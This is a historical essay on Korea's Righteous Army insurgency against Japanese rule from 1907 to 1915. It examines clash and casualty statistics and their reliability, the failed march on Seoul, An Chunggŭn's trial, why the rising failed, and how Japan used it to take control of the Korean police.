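Across the country, the kempeitai posts and the auxiliaries probably did the most to reduce the fighting. The number of clashes peaked in the second quarter of 1908 and had fallen by more than a third by the last quarter. The army's reinforcements arrived in May and most of the auxiliaries between June and August, so nobody can separate their effects on the first part of this decline. But in August the army began to concentrate its scattered troops, and the auxiliaries also made up for a reduction in soldiers when one division relieved another. If the soldiers had been the main cause of the decline, the bands should have recovered then, and outside the south-west they mostly did not. Winter may have helped, though it had not stopped the war from growing a year earlier.

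The military police posts were not enough in Chŏlla, where the fighting grew again in the spring of 1909. A sweep by two regiments and a naval force was decisive there. It removed most of the insurgent leaders in about two months, and clashes nationwide fell by more than half from the third quarter of 1909 to the fourth. Japan could put these forces into one corner of the country only because it no longer needed them elsewhere, whereas in 1907 it had been short of troops almost everywhere.

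The pardon probably mattered less than the number of surrenders suggests. It gave insurgents a way out once staying with a band became dangerous, but it did little where they still had local support and leaders they trusted. The self-defence bands contributed least, and they may have done more harm than good where the Ilchinhoe was unpopular.

The army copied the southern method in Hwanghae, in the north-west, where Shin describes three sweeps between November 1910 and October 1911. The need for three suggests that the method worked less well there, or that the insurgents had learned what to expect.

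## How large was the war, and can the figures be trusted?

Nearly all the totals for this war come from the Japanese side. The insurgents fought in loosely connected bands and had no lasting headquarters to record their numbers or losses, and the few foreigners who reached the fighting saw only a small part of it. The fullest figures are in the garrison army's own history, *Chōsen bōto tōbatsushi* (roughly, "Record of Subduing Riots in Korea"). The headquarters that compiled it was reporting on its own success, though it also admitted that troops had burned whole villages.

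### Clashes

The army's history gives the number of times each force fought the insurgents, from October 1907 to the end of 1910.

| Period | Garrison army | Kempeitai | Korean police | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 1907 | 223 | 10 | 4 | 237 |
| Jan–Mar 1908 | 318 | 5 | 5 | 328 |
| Apr–Jun 1908 | 358 | 82 | 27 | 467 |
| Jul–Sep 1908 | 257 | 98 | 14 | 369 |
| Oct–Dec 1908 | 83 | 190 | 14 | 287 |
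| Jan–Mar 1909 | 68 | 166 | 16 | 250 |
| Apr–Jun 1909 | 87 | 243 | 13 | 343 |
| Jul–Sep 1909 | 70 | 140 | 3 | 213 |
| Oct–Dec 1909 | 66 | 26 | 0 | 92 |
| Jan–Mar 1910 | 6 | 46 | 3 | 55 |
| Apr–Jun 1910 | 2 | 48 | 0 | 50 |
| Jul–Sep 1910 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 24 |
| Oct–Dec 1910 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 18 |

There were 237 recorded clashes in the last quarter of 1907, 1,451 in 1908, 898 in 1909 and 147 in 1910, or 2,733 altogether. They peaked at about five a day in the spring of 1908. The count starts too late to include the mutinies of August 1907 or the first fighting in the central mountains, so the true total is somewhat higher.

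The garrison army did most of the fighting until the autumn of 1908. The kempeitai did more than the army from the last quarter of that year until the last quarter of 1909, when the army was finishing its sweep of the south-west. The Korean police accounted for fewer than 4 per cent of the clashes.

A clash could be very small or very bloody. On 29 May 1908 police near Sunch'ŏn fought a band of 40 men under Cho Kyuha, and Suncheon City's list of local actions gives the capture of four matchlocks as the only result. In September 1909 the Japanese recorded a single clash in the Changhŭng district and 59 Korean dead.

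The number of clashes also depended on how many soldiers and police were out looking for insurgents. This makes the decline in clashes after mid-1908 stronger evidence that the bands were weakening, because the kempeitai was opening hundreds of new posts at the time. If the bands had stayed as strong, more posts should have led to more encounters.

One figure in circulation, more than 1,908 attacks between October 1907 and April 1908, does not fit this series. *Korean guerilla war against Japanese occupation*, an entry in an online list of wars, reproduces it from an old Wikipedia article that attributes it to the army's history. The history's own table has only 1,032 clashes from October to the end of June. The higher number may include attacks on property, but it also looks like the year 1908 mistakenly written as a count.

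### Korean and Japanese dead

In October 1908 a cable from Peking, printed as *Korean Insurgents*, summarised an official Japanese statement that Japanese soldiers and kempei had killed 12,916 insurgents between July 1907 and August 1908. According to the statement, 169 Japanese died in the same period, about one for every 76 insurgents killed.

The insurgents' poor weapons explain part of the difference. But in the battle near Namdaemun, where the Japanese had machine guns and the Koreans ran out of cartridges, about 17 Koreans died for each Japanese, according to the more reliable counts. Insurgents in the hills could often choose when to fight and retreat when they were losing, so combat alone seems unlikely to explain a ratio of Korean to Japanese deaths more than four times as high.

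In the Suncheon City history, Hong Yŏnggi cites a police file for 14,566 insurgents killed between July 1907 and November 1908. The usual figure for the whole war is more than 17,000. A conflict database at the University of Central Arkansas gives this figure and 150 Japanese soldiers dead by 1912. The online list of wars gives 17,736 battle deaths, a figure from the Correlates of War project, an academic dataset on wars since 1816. If that number covers both sides, as it appears to, the Korean share would be about 17,600.

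These figures look like totals taken from the same running count at different times. The count was almost certainly Japanese, because nobody else was collecting reports from the whole country, and its appearance in modern databases does not make it more reliable. Newspapers of the time are not an independent check either. Shin examined the *Kahoku Shinpō*, a paper in the Japanese city of Sendai, and found that most of its reports on the fighting were telegrams from Seoul relaying the garrison army's releases. Other Japanese papers printed much the same telegrams.

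The running count of Korean dead looks odd compared with the number of clashes. It implies about ten deaths per recorded clash up to August 1908, or slightly fewer allowing for the fighting before October 1907. The ratio fell to about five from September to November 1908, and to below three after that. These figures are rough because they combine several sources and assume that clashes were spread evenly within each quarter, but the drop is too large to result from the method.

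This is probably partly because the bands were getting smaller. But the deadliest period was also when troops were burning villages and shooting suspects, so many of the dead may never have taken part in a clash. Officers of small, scattered detachments may also have exaggerated, since they had an obvious reason to report success and their superiors could seldom check.

The official statement listed 169 Japanese dead by August 1908, but the database lists only 150 for a period that lasted about four years longer. The two figures must cover different people. The higher one may include kempei, police or settlers, while the lower one apparently covers only soldiers. If the 169 included settlers, the ratio of losses in combat was even higher than 76 to 1. Both figures may omit Korean policemen and auxiliaries who died on the Japanese side.

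### Two reports of one fight

McKenzie heard about the small fight near Yanggŭn in September 1907 from both the insurgents and the villagers. If the villagers were right, the insurgents reported 40 Japanese when there were 20, and four deaths when there was only one flesh wound.

Yet the two accounts agree about the Korean dead and wounded. The insurgents knew their own losses but were wrong about those of an enemy they had seen from a distance while retreating. Korean claims of heavy Japanese losses therefore deserve little weight without names or some other confirmation.

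The Japanese commander would also have known his own losses. On the Korean side, he would have found two bodies and no wounded, because three of the wounded had escaped and his soldiers had bayoneted the other two. A report of two insurgents killed would have been accurate, but readers in Seoul could not have told from it that the two men were killed after being wounded.

### Wounded men and prisoners

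This helps to explain why Japanese reports contained so few wounded. In most wars the wounded outnumber the dead, but the Japanese count for the south-west in September 1909 was 89 killed and 12 wounded. At that ratio, 17,600 dead would correspond to about 2,400 wounded.

The old Wikipedia article lists more than 37,000 wounded without citing a source. That might be a reasonable guess at how many Koreans were hurt, but it is very unlikely to be a Japanese count. A figure of about 3,700 would fit the pattern of Japanese counts much better, so somebody may have added a zero.

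The number of prisoners is also uncertain, but it was larger than the death reports alone would suggest. The Japanese took about 2,700 prisoners in the South Chŏlla operations of early 1908 and the sweep of 1909 combined. In the 1908 operations, according to Suncheon City, they captured almost as many men as they killed. In the 1909 sweep they captured about four times as many as they killed. They were evidently taking a larger share of their opponents alive by 1909, which fits the fall in deaths per clash.

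### Villagers and uncounted deaths

The official statement counted all 12,916 of the dead as insurgents, which cannot be right. McKenzie heard in many places that soldiers had shot men they only suspected of helping the rebels, and he concluded that much of the killing was indiscriminate and meant to create terror. Shin also finds that Japanese troops used force without distinguishing villagers from insurgents. Soldiers who shot farmers by mistake had good reason to report them as rebels.

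Counting villagers as insurgents inflates the number of dead fighters but not the total number of Korean dead. The count probably missed other deaths. Wounded men who escaped might die days later in the hills. Thousands of families spent the winter of 1907–08 without their houses or much of their harvest, and nobody recorded how many people died of cold or hunger. A count of men killed by troops would not include prisoners whom the courts later hanged, such as the 225 or so whom Chŏn Pyŏngmu identified in the execution notices for 1910–1917. It would also leave out the Ilchinhoe members and other Koreans whom the insurgents killed.

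The totals also depend on the end date. The army's table ends in December 1910, but there were large sweeps in Hwanghae the following year. The Arkansas database ends the rising in 1912, while McKenzie, relying on official Japanese statements, put its final suppression in 1915. Clashes were already rare by the end of 1910, though, so the later years can have added little to the total.

### How many insurgents?

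Hong, citing the garrison army's record, gives a total of about 140,000 insurgents who fought the Japanese over roughly five years from 1907. This total almost certainly counts many of the same men several times, which would make the number of Koreans who joined the rising smaller.

A total of 140,000 insurgents works out to about 51 for each of the 2,733 recorded clashes. That is close to the band sizes the army was reporting. In May 1908 the *Yomiuri* repeated reports from the troops that bands usually had 30 or 50 men, and sometimes 300 or 400. The total therefore looks like the sum of the estimated band sizes from every clash.

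The same bands fought repeatedly. Hong Pŏmdo's fought about forty times, so if it averaged 50 men, it would have added 2,000 to the total. An Kyuhong's band was the most active in the Sunch'ŏn list. In many other entries the Japanese wrote only that the leader was unknown, so a clerk adding up the figures could not have removed the repetitions. The estimates were also rough, since soldiers were guessing the size of bands that were usually trying to hide or escape.

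Deaths and surrenders give another rough estimate of how many people fought. By November 1908 the Japanese had reported 14,566 insurgents killed, and by October 8,728 had surrendered. Together these make about 23,000, not counting prisoners or men still in the field. This is not a firm minimum, because some of the dead were villagers and some of the men who surrendered may have rejoined a band and died later. Still, it suggests that tens of thousands of people fought at some point, probably well below 140,000.

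Far fewer insurgents were active at any one time. In September 1909, the Japanese estimated that there were about 1,000 in South Chŏlla, then the main centre of resistance. They may have missed many, but even several times that number would have been a small force for a whole province.

### How many troops?

According to McKenzie's 1920 book, a high Japanese official testified at Bethell's trial in June 1908 that about 20,000 troops were putting down the disturbances and that about half the country was in armed resistance. The official had some reason to make the situation sound serious, because the prosecution needed to show that Bethell's articles were dangerous. But Japanese officials in Seoul had spent the previous year playing the rising down, and admitting that the protectorate had lost control of so much of the country was embarrassing.

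The number of troops is easier to accept than the estimate of half the country, because it fits the roughly two divisions that Japan had in Korea by then. It is unclear whether the official included the kempeitai. By the end of 1908 the kempeitai and the Korean police together had about 11,000 members, more than half of them Korean. Adding them to an army of 20,000 would give about 31,000 armed men on the Japanese side, though the true figure was probably a little lower because the army had shrunk by then.

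Many more soldiers served in Korea at some point than were stationed there at any one time. From May 1909 Japan kept one division in the north and two regiments in the south, and it generally replaced them every two years until 1916. Shin finds that every division in the Japanese army sent men to Korea during these years.

### What recent historians accept

Recent historians have mostly kept the Japanese count of the dead but rejected the Japanese description of them. Hong repeats the police file's figure of 14,566 without adjustment, but writes of Koreans slaughtered defending their country. Shin gives about 18,000 killed between 1906 and 1915 and calls the campaign a colonial war of conquest. Shin's figure covers a longer period than the usual total but is only slightly higher, as one would expect if most of the deaths came before 1909.

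About 18,000 is probably the best available figure for Koreans killed by Japanese forces. Inflated reports would make it too high and unreported deaths would make it too low, but there is no good way to measure either. The figure is much less reliable as a count of insurgents killed, because the totals do not separate fighters from villagers whom soldiers shot on suspicion.

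## Why did the insurgency fail?

Small bands that seldom acted together did most of the fighting. Their one attempt at a national campaign came in the winter of 1907–08, when leaders from several provinces combined their forces and marched on Seoul. A small advance party got near the city, but the alliance never came close to taking it.

### The march on Seoul

At the end of August 1907 Yi Ŭnch'an and Yi Kujae brought about 500 men to Yi Inyŏng and asked him to lead them. Yi Inyŏng was a well-known Confucian scholar who had fought in the rising of 1895–96 and then settled with his family at Mun'gyŏng, in the south-east. He agreed, began his rising at Wŏnju on 2 September and sent appeals to every province. In November he called the bands to Yangju, just north of Seoul. Their leaders formed an alliance named after Korea's thirteen provinces and made Yi Inyŏng commander-in-chief. Hŏ Wi, a former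 judge of Korea's high court, became his military director.

The alliance had 48 bands and more than 10,000 men, according to Yang Sŏngsuk (2006) in *日帝下 西大門刑務所 硏究*, a study of the Seoul prison where many insurgent leaders died. About 3,000 were former soldiers or other trained men with modern rifles. The total comes from the record of Yi Inyŏng's 1909 arrest and may be his own estimate.

Both numbers look high. Japan had dissolved an army of only 6,000 to 9,000 men, most of whom gave up their weapons peacefully, so 3,000 trained riflemen in one place is hard to believe. *Japan's Colonization of Korea* (Dudden 2005) cites a Residency-General figure of 11,400 insurgents in the late spring of 1908, apparently for the whole country. The Japanese may have missed many men, but nearly as many are unlikely to have gathered at Yangju a few months earlier, before the war reached its height.

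Late in January 1908 about 300 men reached a point 30 *ri* (about 12 kilometres) outside Seoul's East Gate. The other bands failed to arrive as agreed, and the Japanese attacked first. The 300 fought back but had to withdraw. Yang names Hŏ Wi as their leader, but in a Korean chronicle that Yang quotes, the leader is Yi Inyŏng himself.

On 28 January Yi Inyŏng learned that his father had died. He left Hŏ in charge and went home to Mun'gyŏng. Confucian custom required a son to withdraw from public life and mourn a parent into the third year, and even ministers normally resigned to do so. After his arrest Yi told his interrogators that he had failed his country and had not seen his father's face again, so he was guilty towards both and could only die. He seems to have felt both duties strongly, rather than to have used the funeral as an excuse.

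His departure probably did not decide the campaign, though later writers have often criticised him for it. If the chronicle is right that he led the advance party, the attack had probably failed before he left. Yang, following the historian O Yŏngsŏp, also finds that the alliance had run out of ammunition. Had he stayed, he would still have had few cartridges and no contact with most of his bands.

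Yi also probably did not expect to take Seoul by storm. He told the Japanese that he had meant to bring his army to the capital and argue with the resident general. If that failed, he said, he would kill the ministers who had signed the treaties and form a new government from men he trusted.

In April 1908 Hŏ and other leaders issued a new call to arms, and in May he sent Itō a list of thirty demands, beginning with the restoration of Kojong, the return of Korea's diplomatic rights and the abolition of the Residency-General. He was planning a second march when a captured insurgent gave him away under torture. A Japanese captain and 40 kempei seized him on 11 June.

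Dudden dates the main push on Seoul to the late spring of 1908, which fits Hŏ's second plan better than the winter march. She also writes that Hŏ was captured early in the year and tortured to death that summer. Yang's account is more convincing, because a Seoul newspaper reported Hŏ's arrest on 19 June and a relative of Hŏ's described his hanging. The relative dates the hanging to 27 September, which is probably a lunar date equivalent to 21 October.

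### Commoners and the alliance

Sin Tolsŏk, the best-known commoner among the commanders, had no place in the alliance's leadership. He was an uneducated farmer who eventually led some 3,000 men in Kyŏngsang, but the alliance chose Pak Chŏngbin to command that province. The usual explanation is that the yangban leaders would not accept a commoner as an equal.

There was a precedent in 1896, when the scholar Yu Insŏk executed one of his best fighters, a commoner named Kim Paeksŏn, who had quarrelled with a yangban officer over the officer's failure to send him reinforcements. *고등학교 역사 교과서 서술 분석과 개선 방향 제안* (2022), a thesis on how school textbooks describe the insurgents, discusses both Kim and Sin in connection with conflict over rank.

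But the evidence in Sin's case is circumstantial. He fought near the east coast, far from Yangju, and may simply not have come. Min Kŭngho had been only a sergeant-major, yet he was the alliance's commander for Kangwŏn province, so a low army rank evidently did not disqualify a man. Yi Ŭnch'an later worked with Kim Sumin, a farmer who led a band north of Seoul. Rank probably made cooperation harder, but nobody has shown that it kept Sin out.

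### The appeal to the consulates

Yi Inyŏng also wanted foreign governments to recognise the rising as a war. In September 1907 he sent an aide, Kim Seyŏng, to Seoul with an appeal for the foreign consulates, and he posted a manifesto to Koreans in Honolulu and San Francisco. Later he and Hŏ declared that Japan had "violated international law in waging war on us".

Hŏ had been making this kind of argument since 1904. In February of that year, Japan signed a protocol that guaranteed Korea's independence and territorial integrity but also let Japanese troops occupy strategic points. That summer, as Dudden describes, Hŏ and his associates published a manifesto calling on Koreans to defend their "territorial integrity", a phrase from the protocol. Hŏ argued that the right to occupy strategic points contradicted the guarantee, so the agreement broke the basic principles of international law.

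The insurgents were in effect asking to be recognized as a belligerent, a party to a war with legal rights and duties. Under the 1899 Hague rules on land warfare, volunteers could qualify if they had a responsible commander, wore a sign visible at a distance, carried their weapons openly and obeyed the laws of war. Captors had to treat such men as prisoners of war and could not punish them merely for fighting. The rules also forbade killing men who had surrendered.

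These rules covered wars between the states that had accepted them. Rebels inside a state depended on recognition, which foreign governments usually considered only if the rebels held territory, governed it and had an organised army. Britain had recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent in 1861, during the American Civil War, which let it borrow money and buy supplies in Britain, although Britain remained neutral.

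Foreign recognition would have done little for the Koreans, and it would not have obliged any government to help them. It might have saved some captives from execution, but only if Japan had accepted it too. Foreign merchants would have been freer to sell the insurgents weapons, but the insurgents held no port, and the Japanese navy could have stopped the ships.

The insurgents' legal case also had serious weaknesses. They held no territory for long, and many fought in ordinary clothes. The manifesto of September 1907 called on Koreans to kill all Japanese, not just soldiers, which no law of war allowed. Yi Inyŏng later said that he had wanted to expel every foreigner from Korea, an aim that would probably not have appealed to the consuls.

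A better case for recognition as belligerents would probably have failed too. The foreign legations had closed, leaving only consuls in Seoul, who could not recognise a belligerent on their own authority. Dudden points out that the powers held their commercial privileges in Korea through Japan, and that recognising a war there would have encouraged rebels in their own colonies, from Algeria to the Philippines.

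The status of the protectorate was not entirely settled, however. Song Jiye (2026), in *을사보호조약의 효력을 둘러싼 논쟁*, describes a dispute between Japan and Russia over whether the Korean or the Japanese emperor should accredit Russia's new consul general in Seoul. Both governments sought the other powers' support, and Japan worried that those powers might not accept the 1905 treaty. But Russia was arguing about its own consul, and the dispute does not show that any power would have supported Korean rebels.

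Japan called the insurgents *bōto*, or "rioters", a word that was an insult but also had a legal use. A riot is a crime under a country's own laws, so if the insurgents were rioters, there was no war and their captured leaders were criminals. Japan could also point out that it was acting for the Korean emperor, whose government had asked for its troops. When a prosecutor asked Yi Ŭnch'an why he had rebelled, Yi answered that he was trying to recover his country from the Japanese, who had taken it, and that no one could call this rebellion.

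### An Chunggŭn's trial

An Chunggŭn made the same claim in a Japanese court. He had seen the army disbanded in Seoul on 1 August 1907 and left the country soon afterwards. In October he reached the Korean settlements in Russia's Maritime Province, where he joined the Righteous Army.

*安重根のロシア沿海州地域における義兵闘争* (Park Min-young, 2023) reconstructs An Chunggŭn's service with the Righteous Army in the Russian Maritime Province. In July 1908 about 1,000 men from Russian territory raided Hamgyŏng, and An commanded about 200 of them. His men killed four Japanese soldiers at Hongŭidong, near the Tumen River, and on 10 July drove off the garrison of a military police post at Sinasan. An then freed his prisoners, over the protests of his comrades, because he believed international law required it. A Japanese report that lists three soldiers as having returned after the fight is consistent with this account.

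On 26 October 1909 An shot Itō at the railway station in Harbin, Manchuria. At his trial he described himself as a lieutenant general of the Righteous Army. According to Lee, in *Lee Isul's Magnifier*, An argued that Korea and Japan were at war, that he had done his duty as a soldier, and that the court should therefore judge him as a prisoner of war. *Independence activist Ahn Jung-geun's final prison calligraphy unveiled* (2026) links this argument to his interest in *Elements of International Law* (1836), a widely translated book by the American jurist Henry Wheaton. The Japanese court at Port Arthur treated the killing as murder and sentenced him to death on 14 February 1910. He was hanged on 26 March.

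The shooting is hard to accept as a lawful act of war. Itō was a civilian who had left the Residency-General months before. An wore civilian clothes and hid his pistol, and Harbin was in China, which was not at war. The killing was also not a normal military operation. Early in 1909 An and eleven companions had each cut off the end of a finger as a pledge to fight for independence, but Park finds that none of the others took part. Park still considers the killing part of the Righteous Army's war, as An did.

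An's objection to the court was stronger. Japan based its claim to try him on the 1905 treaty, which made Japanese consuls responsible for Koreans abroad. *Japan's Colonization of Korea in Light of International Law* cites a 1963 report of the United Nations International Law Commission that listed the treaty as void because Japan had coerced Korea's representatives. If the treaty was void, Japan had no right to try An on that basis, though a Japanese court in 1910 was unlikely to agree. Song also warns that judging the treaty by the international law of the time may end up justifying Japan, because the imperial powers had made that law.

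### Weapons, suppliers and a base

The insurgents had almost no chance of driving Japan out by force. Japan had 19 divisions and used the equivalent of only about two in Korea. It had also just lost more than 80,000 men in a war with Russia over the country. A more useful question is what could have made the insurgency long and damaging enough for Japan to settle for less control.

Shortage of ammunition is the most obvious cause of defeat, but the insurgents probably would have lost the war even with better weapons. The shortage had already ruined the march on Seoul, and with enough cartridges the alliance might have reached the city and fought there for some days. But trained soldiers had lost the battle near Namdaemun in a morning, and not only because their cartridges ran out. Better weapons would have increased Japanese casualties and kept some bands in the field longer.

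At least one insurgent commander had thousands of dollars to spend but nobody to buy from, and no foreign government wanted to supply the insurgents. Kwon's thesis on Anglo-Korean relations describes how Britain gave up hope of an independent Korea and worked with Japan against Russia. *Japan's Response to Korea's Dispatch of Special Envoy* (Han) explains that Russia turned its attention back to Europe after its defeat by Japan and the revolution at home. In a secret agreement of July 1907, Russia promised not to interfere in Japan's relations with Korea.

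Weapons from a neighbouring state could probably have changed the war more than anything the insurgents did themselves. The north-east had a long border with China and a short one with Russia, and its hunters could already shoot. A steady supply of rifles there might have tied down Japanese troops for years. But Russia would have risked another war with Japan by sending them, and China was too weak to try.

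The raid of July 1908 showed that a base in Russia, without a government behind it, could help insurgents prepare and give survivors somewhere to go, but could not protect them deep inside Korea. The raiders planned to join Hong Pŏmdo's band and other insurgents in Hamgyŏng. By 18 July about 400 of them were near the town of Hoeryŏng, but the Japanese defeated them badly at Yŏngsan three days later. An took more than a month to get back to Russia, where his friends barely recognised him. Support for more raids fell sharply among the Koreans there.

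### Separate bands

The insurgents depended on local leaders and money, which made it hard to plan together. In 1908 they had no headquarters that could move ammunition between provinces or replace a commander, so losing one man could do a lot of damage. The Korea JoongAng Daily (2024), in *항일 독립투쟁의 고난 담은 의병 문서, 조국으로 돌아오다*, quotes a letter from a collection of insurgent papers that had just returned to Korea. The letter's writer feared that a younger brother's capture had disappointed some of the bands and made them lose discipline.

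Discipline among the insurgents was often poor. Kim Ku, later a leader of the Korean government in exile, was glad to learn in about 1911 that most of his fellow prisoners in Seoul were insurgents, but he soon decided that many of them behaved like robbers. One boasted that he had been Hŏ Wi's chief of staff, and Kim thought Hŏ had been bound to fail with such a man in that post. The prisoner may have been lying, and Kim later felt ashamed of judging the men so harshly.

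A more united army might have lost sooner. The bands survived the encirclements of 1907 because they could scatter, while the alliance gave the Japanese a large force to attack near their main garrison. A united command would have been more useful for timing attacks in different provinces than for assembling one army. Coordinated attacks might have delayed the sweep of Chŏlla in 1909 by keeping Japanese troops busy elsewhere. By the end of November 1909, the Japanese had killed or captured 10 of the 16 leaders whom Suncheon City lists around Sunch'ŏn.

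Divisions of rank probably mattered less than the shortage of supplies. If Sin Tolsŏk had brought 3,000 more men to Yangju, the alliance would not have had enough food and cartridges for them. By 1909 commoners led many of the bands, and the Japanese defeated those bands too.

### Villagers and informers

Fear of reprisals made it harder for insurgents to find food and shelter, but careful leaders such as Yi Ŭnch'an could still win a great deal of help. After the march on Seoul, he fought around the Imjin River, north of the capital. According to the Japanese army's own history, which Yang quotes, he asked township and village heads for supplies instead of taking them from poor households. He paid on time and issued notes that people could later exchange for money. Farmers kept watch for him, reported on Japanese movements and refused to tell the troops where he was.

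The Japanese caught Yi despite this support. He had decided that the war inside Korea was reaching its limits and wanted to train an army in Kando. Some Koreans in Seoul learned of the plan and set a trap by sending a man to offer him money for it. The Japanese arrested him on 31 March 1909 and hanged him that June.

Mun T'aesu, who had fought from the southern mountains since 1905, was caught in a similar way. In the autumn of 1911, a relative by marriage and an old friend invited him for a drink, then broke his legs with an iron hammer. A township head had arranged the attack, and a local newspaper reported that the authorities rewarded him and the others involved. Mun died in prison in Seoul in 1913.

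Besides informers, Japan had Korean auxiliaries and policemen. Of the causes of the defeat that Koreans themselves could have changed, collaboration probably did most to shorten the war. Even without it, Japan could have sent more troops at greater expense.

The insurgents also found it very hard to prevent collaboration. Some Koreans helped Japan for money, some out of fear and some because they had suffered under the old government. Killing suspected collaborators frightened some people into silence but gave others a reason to seek Japanese protection.

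### Japanese numbers and communications

Japan's greatest advantage was its ability to replace its losses and move troops where it needed them. It brought men by sea, moved them by rail and directed them by telegraph. *The Battle Maps in the Journal of Armed Forces of Japanese Army* credits maps with the victory in the south-west. These maps became much more useful once Japan had enough soldiers and informers to search the places on them.

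In 1907 the Japanese had few posts in the central mountains and could not trap the insurgent bands there. Better Korean attacks on the railway and telegraph might have prolonged that situation, but Japan could repair the lines under guard and land troops at several ports. To stop the landings, the insurgents would have needed a navy or a foreign ally that had one.

Foreign support is the only missing factor that seems likely to have changed the outcome by itself. More ammunition, better coordination or less Korean collaboration with Japan would probably have only delayed defeat, because none of them would have given the insurgents an army that could hold Seoul. Together, they might have made the war much more expensive for Japan.

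### Exile and the last bands

The survivors who crossed into Manchuria and the Russian Far East found large Korean communities there, but also new disagreements. Some veterans wanted to restore the monarchy, while younger exiles increasingly wanted a republic. In 1919 former insurgents in Manchuria founded the Righteous Army Command, a monarchist force of about 200 men that later fought republicans.

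Hong Pŏmdo was among the commanders of the Korean exiles who fought Japanese troops at Pongodong in June 1920 and around Ch'ŏngsanni that October. Koreans remember both battles as victories. Lee (2020), in *The Hidden Hero of the Victory at Bongodong and Cheongsanri Battles*, writes that after Pongodong the Japanese army sent a large force into Kando, where it operated for about eight months and destroyed the exiles' bases and Korean villages. The border had protected the insurgents from pursuit for about ten years only because Japan had chosen not to cross it in strength.

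Inside Korea a few leaders held out after annexation. One was Yi Sŏgyong, from Imsil in North Chŏlla, whom the Japanese called the chief of the "rioters" and executed in 1914. Han Killo (2025) studied the poems Yi wrote in prison and found in them both defiance and distress at leaving his family. Ch'ae Ŭngŏn, whom historians usually consider the last Righteous Army commander in Korea, fought on in the north until the Japanese captured him in July 1915.

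## How was the resistance used to justify deeper control?

Between October 1907 and June 1910, while its forces were suppressing the insurgents, Japan took over the Korean police in stages and put the kempeitai in charge of them. It usually justified these steps by citing the need for order. The insurgency may have been only a pretext for taking powers Japan already wanted and would have taken anyway, or it may also have changed what Japan did.

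| Date | What Japan gained | Reason given | Earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1907 | Public order became the kempeitai's main duty | Keeping public order | Garrison officers asked for this in 1905 |
| November 1907 | Kempei could help exercise the Korean government's police powers | The Korean premier's request | The army took over such powers without asking during the war with Russia |
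| May 1908 | The garrison commander directed the Korean police | Suppressing "the bandits" | The garrison asked for something similar in March 1905 |
| June–July 1908 | Governors friendly to Japan, with a police department in each province | Reform of provincial government | Itō had been working to control local officials since 1906 |
| July 1908 | The kempeitai handled rebellion and could command the police in such cases | Ending disputes between the two forces | Akashi claimed a wider power in 1907 |
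| June 1910 | The head of the kempeitai commanded all police | Korea's police system was incomplete | Hasegawa wanted the kempeitai to have all police powers in 1905 |

### The kempeitai and the Korean police in 1907

Akashi interpreted the ordinance of October 1907 broadly. He told Matsui, the Japanese head of the Korean government's police bureau, that because Korea was under Japan's protection, its police would naturally obey the kempeitai. Matsui doubted that a Japanese ordinance could legally give the kempeitai authority over another government's police. He himself wanted to put more Japanese into the Korean force, so his objection was not a defense of Korean control.

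The garrison army had wanted this role for the kempeitai well before the insurgency. In May 1905 its chief of staff, Ōtani, argued that the kempeitai was more useful than the consular police because martial law allowed it to deal with Koreans as well as Japanese. That January, the Japanese had told the Korean government that Korean soldiers and police must not interfere in keeping public order. Itō reversed this policy in 1906, so the ordinance partly restored a position that the kempeitai had held during the war with Russia.

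In November 1907 Yi Wan-yong asked Itō to let the kempeitai help exercise the Korean government's police authority when necessary. Itō agreed and informed Akashi. The request made Matsui's legal objection less important, because kempei could now say they were acting for the Korean government. Itō had obtained a similar letter from Yi before the army was disbanded, and he may well have prompted this one too. But Yi had his own reason to want protection, since insurgents were calling for his death.

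### The army takes command in May 1908

The May 1908 agreement is the measure most clearly connected with the fighting. The original seems to be lost, but a Japanese law journal printed part of the text in 1917, and Akashi mentioned the agreement in a letter of 8 May 1908. According to the printed text, circumstances "presently" required the Korean police, the garrison army and the kempeitai to coordinate their actions against the bandits, so the Korean police would come under the garrison commander.

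Daily meetings between representatives of the three forces were reasonable during a guerrilla war, because the forces were looking for the same small bands and sometimes worked against one another. In this case, at least, Japan relaxed an emergency arrangement when fighting eased: from October 1908, as clashes became less frequent, the representatives met only when necessary.

The army had tried to get part of this power three years earlier. In March 1905 Ochiai Toyosaburō, then the garrison's chief of staff, asked that Japanese policemen in Korean service take instructions on public order from the army commander in their district. The Japanese foreign minister refused for the time being, and in July the government in Tokyo decided to leave relations between the forces as they were. The 1908 agreement went further than Ochiai's proposal because it covered the whole Korean police.

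Japanese leaders were also less worried about foreign opinion by then. In an editorial of 20 May 1908, the *Chōsen shinpō* suggested that Itō had feared criticism from abroad but now saw that he could suppress the insurgents severely without losing the sympathy of the Western powers. This was only the newspaper's guess, but it is plausible because foreign governments had done little about the burned villages, and Britain was about to prosecute Bethell for the second time.

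### Governors and the division of duties

In June 1908 the Residency-General had many long-serving provincial governors dismissed and replaced them with Koreans friendly to Japan. A reform the following month created a police department in each province, headed by a Japanese official, and gave the governor authority over it. Some historians think the governors already had much of this authority, so the reform may have changed less in practice than on paper.

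The new governors solved a problem for the police. In January Matsui had secretly taken direct command of the provincial police, bypassing the governors. He later gave up this power except in emergencies because he feared damaging relations with them. Governors who supported Japan would presumably cause fewer difficulties, and the police could respond to the bands more quickly.

The agreement of July 1907 had already given Japan a veto over senior appointments, and Itō had been working to weaken local officials since 1906, so Japan did not need the insurgency to obtain the power to replace governors. The fighting probably affected the timing of the replacements more than their purpose.

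In July 1908 Itō tried to settle the rivalry between the kempeitai and the civil police. Matsui wanted to divide their work by territory or by type of duty, but his talks with Akashi failed. Itō intervened, and the Japanese vice minister of the interior, Oka Kishichirō, reached an agreement with Akashi that Matsui learned about only later.

Under the agreement, the kempeitai investigated and prevented offences against the state, the recruitment of rebels and the gathering of robber bands. The police kept their other duties, but this division could be relaxed in emergencies or where one force had no post. The most important clause gave the kempeitai command over the police whenever its duties required it. A kempeitai officer looking for rebels could therefore give orders to policemen who otherwise worked for the Korean government.

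Matsui complained to Itō that this might harm public order. Akashi, by contrast, thought the power too narrow. He wanted command "whenever necessary to maintain unity with the police", which would have let him give orders in almost any case. Itō accepted wording that limited the power to rebellion and related crimes. Akashi was therefore already asking for more than he needed to fight the insurgents.

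### Akashi's plan for the villages

On 19 May 1908, while the fighting was at its worst, Akashi wrote to Terauchi that Japan could soon subdue the insurgents for the time being. To end resistance permanently, he argued, Japan had to reform local government, increase the number of military police and distribute them "in small groups to every village". He described this as the basis of Japanese rule in Korea.

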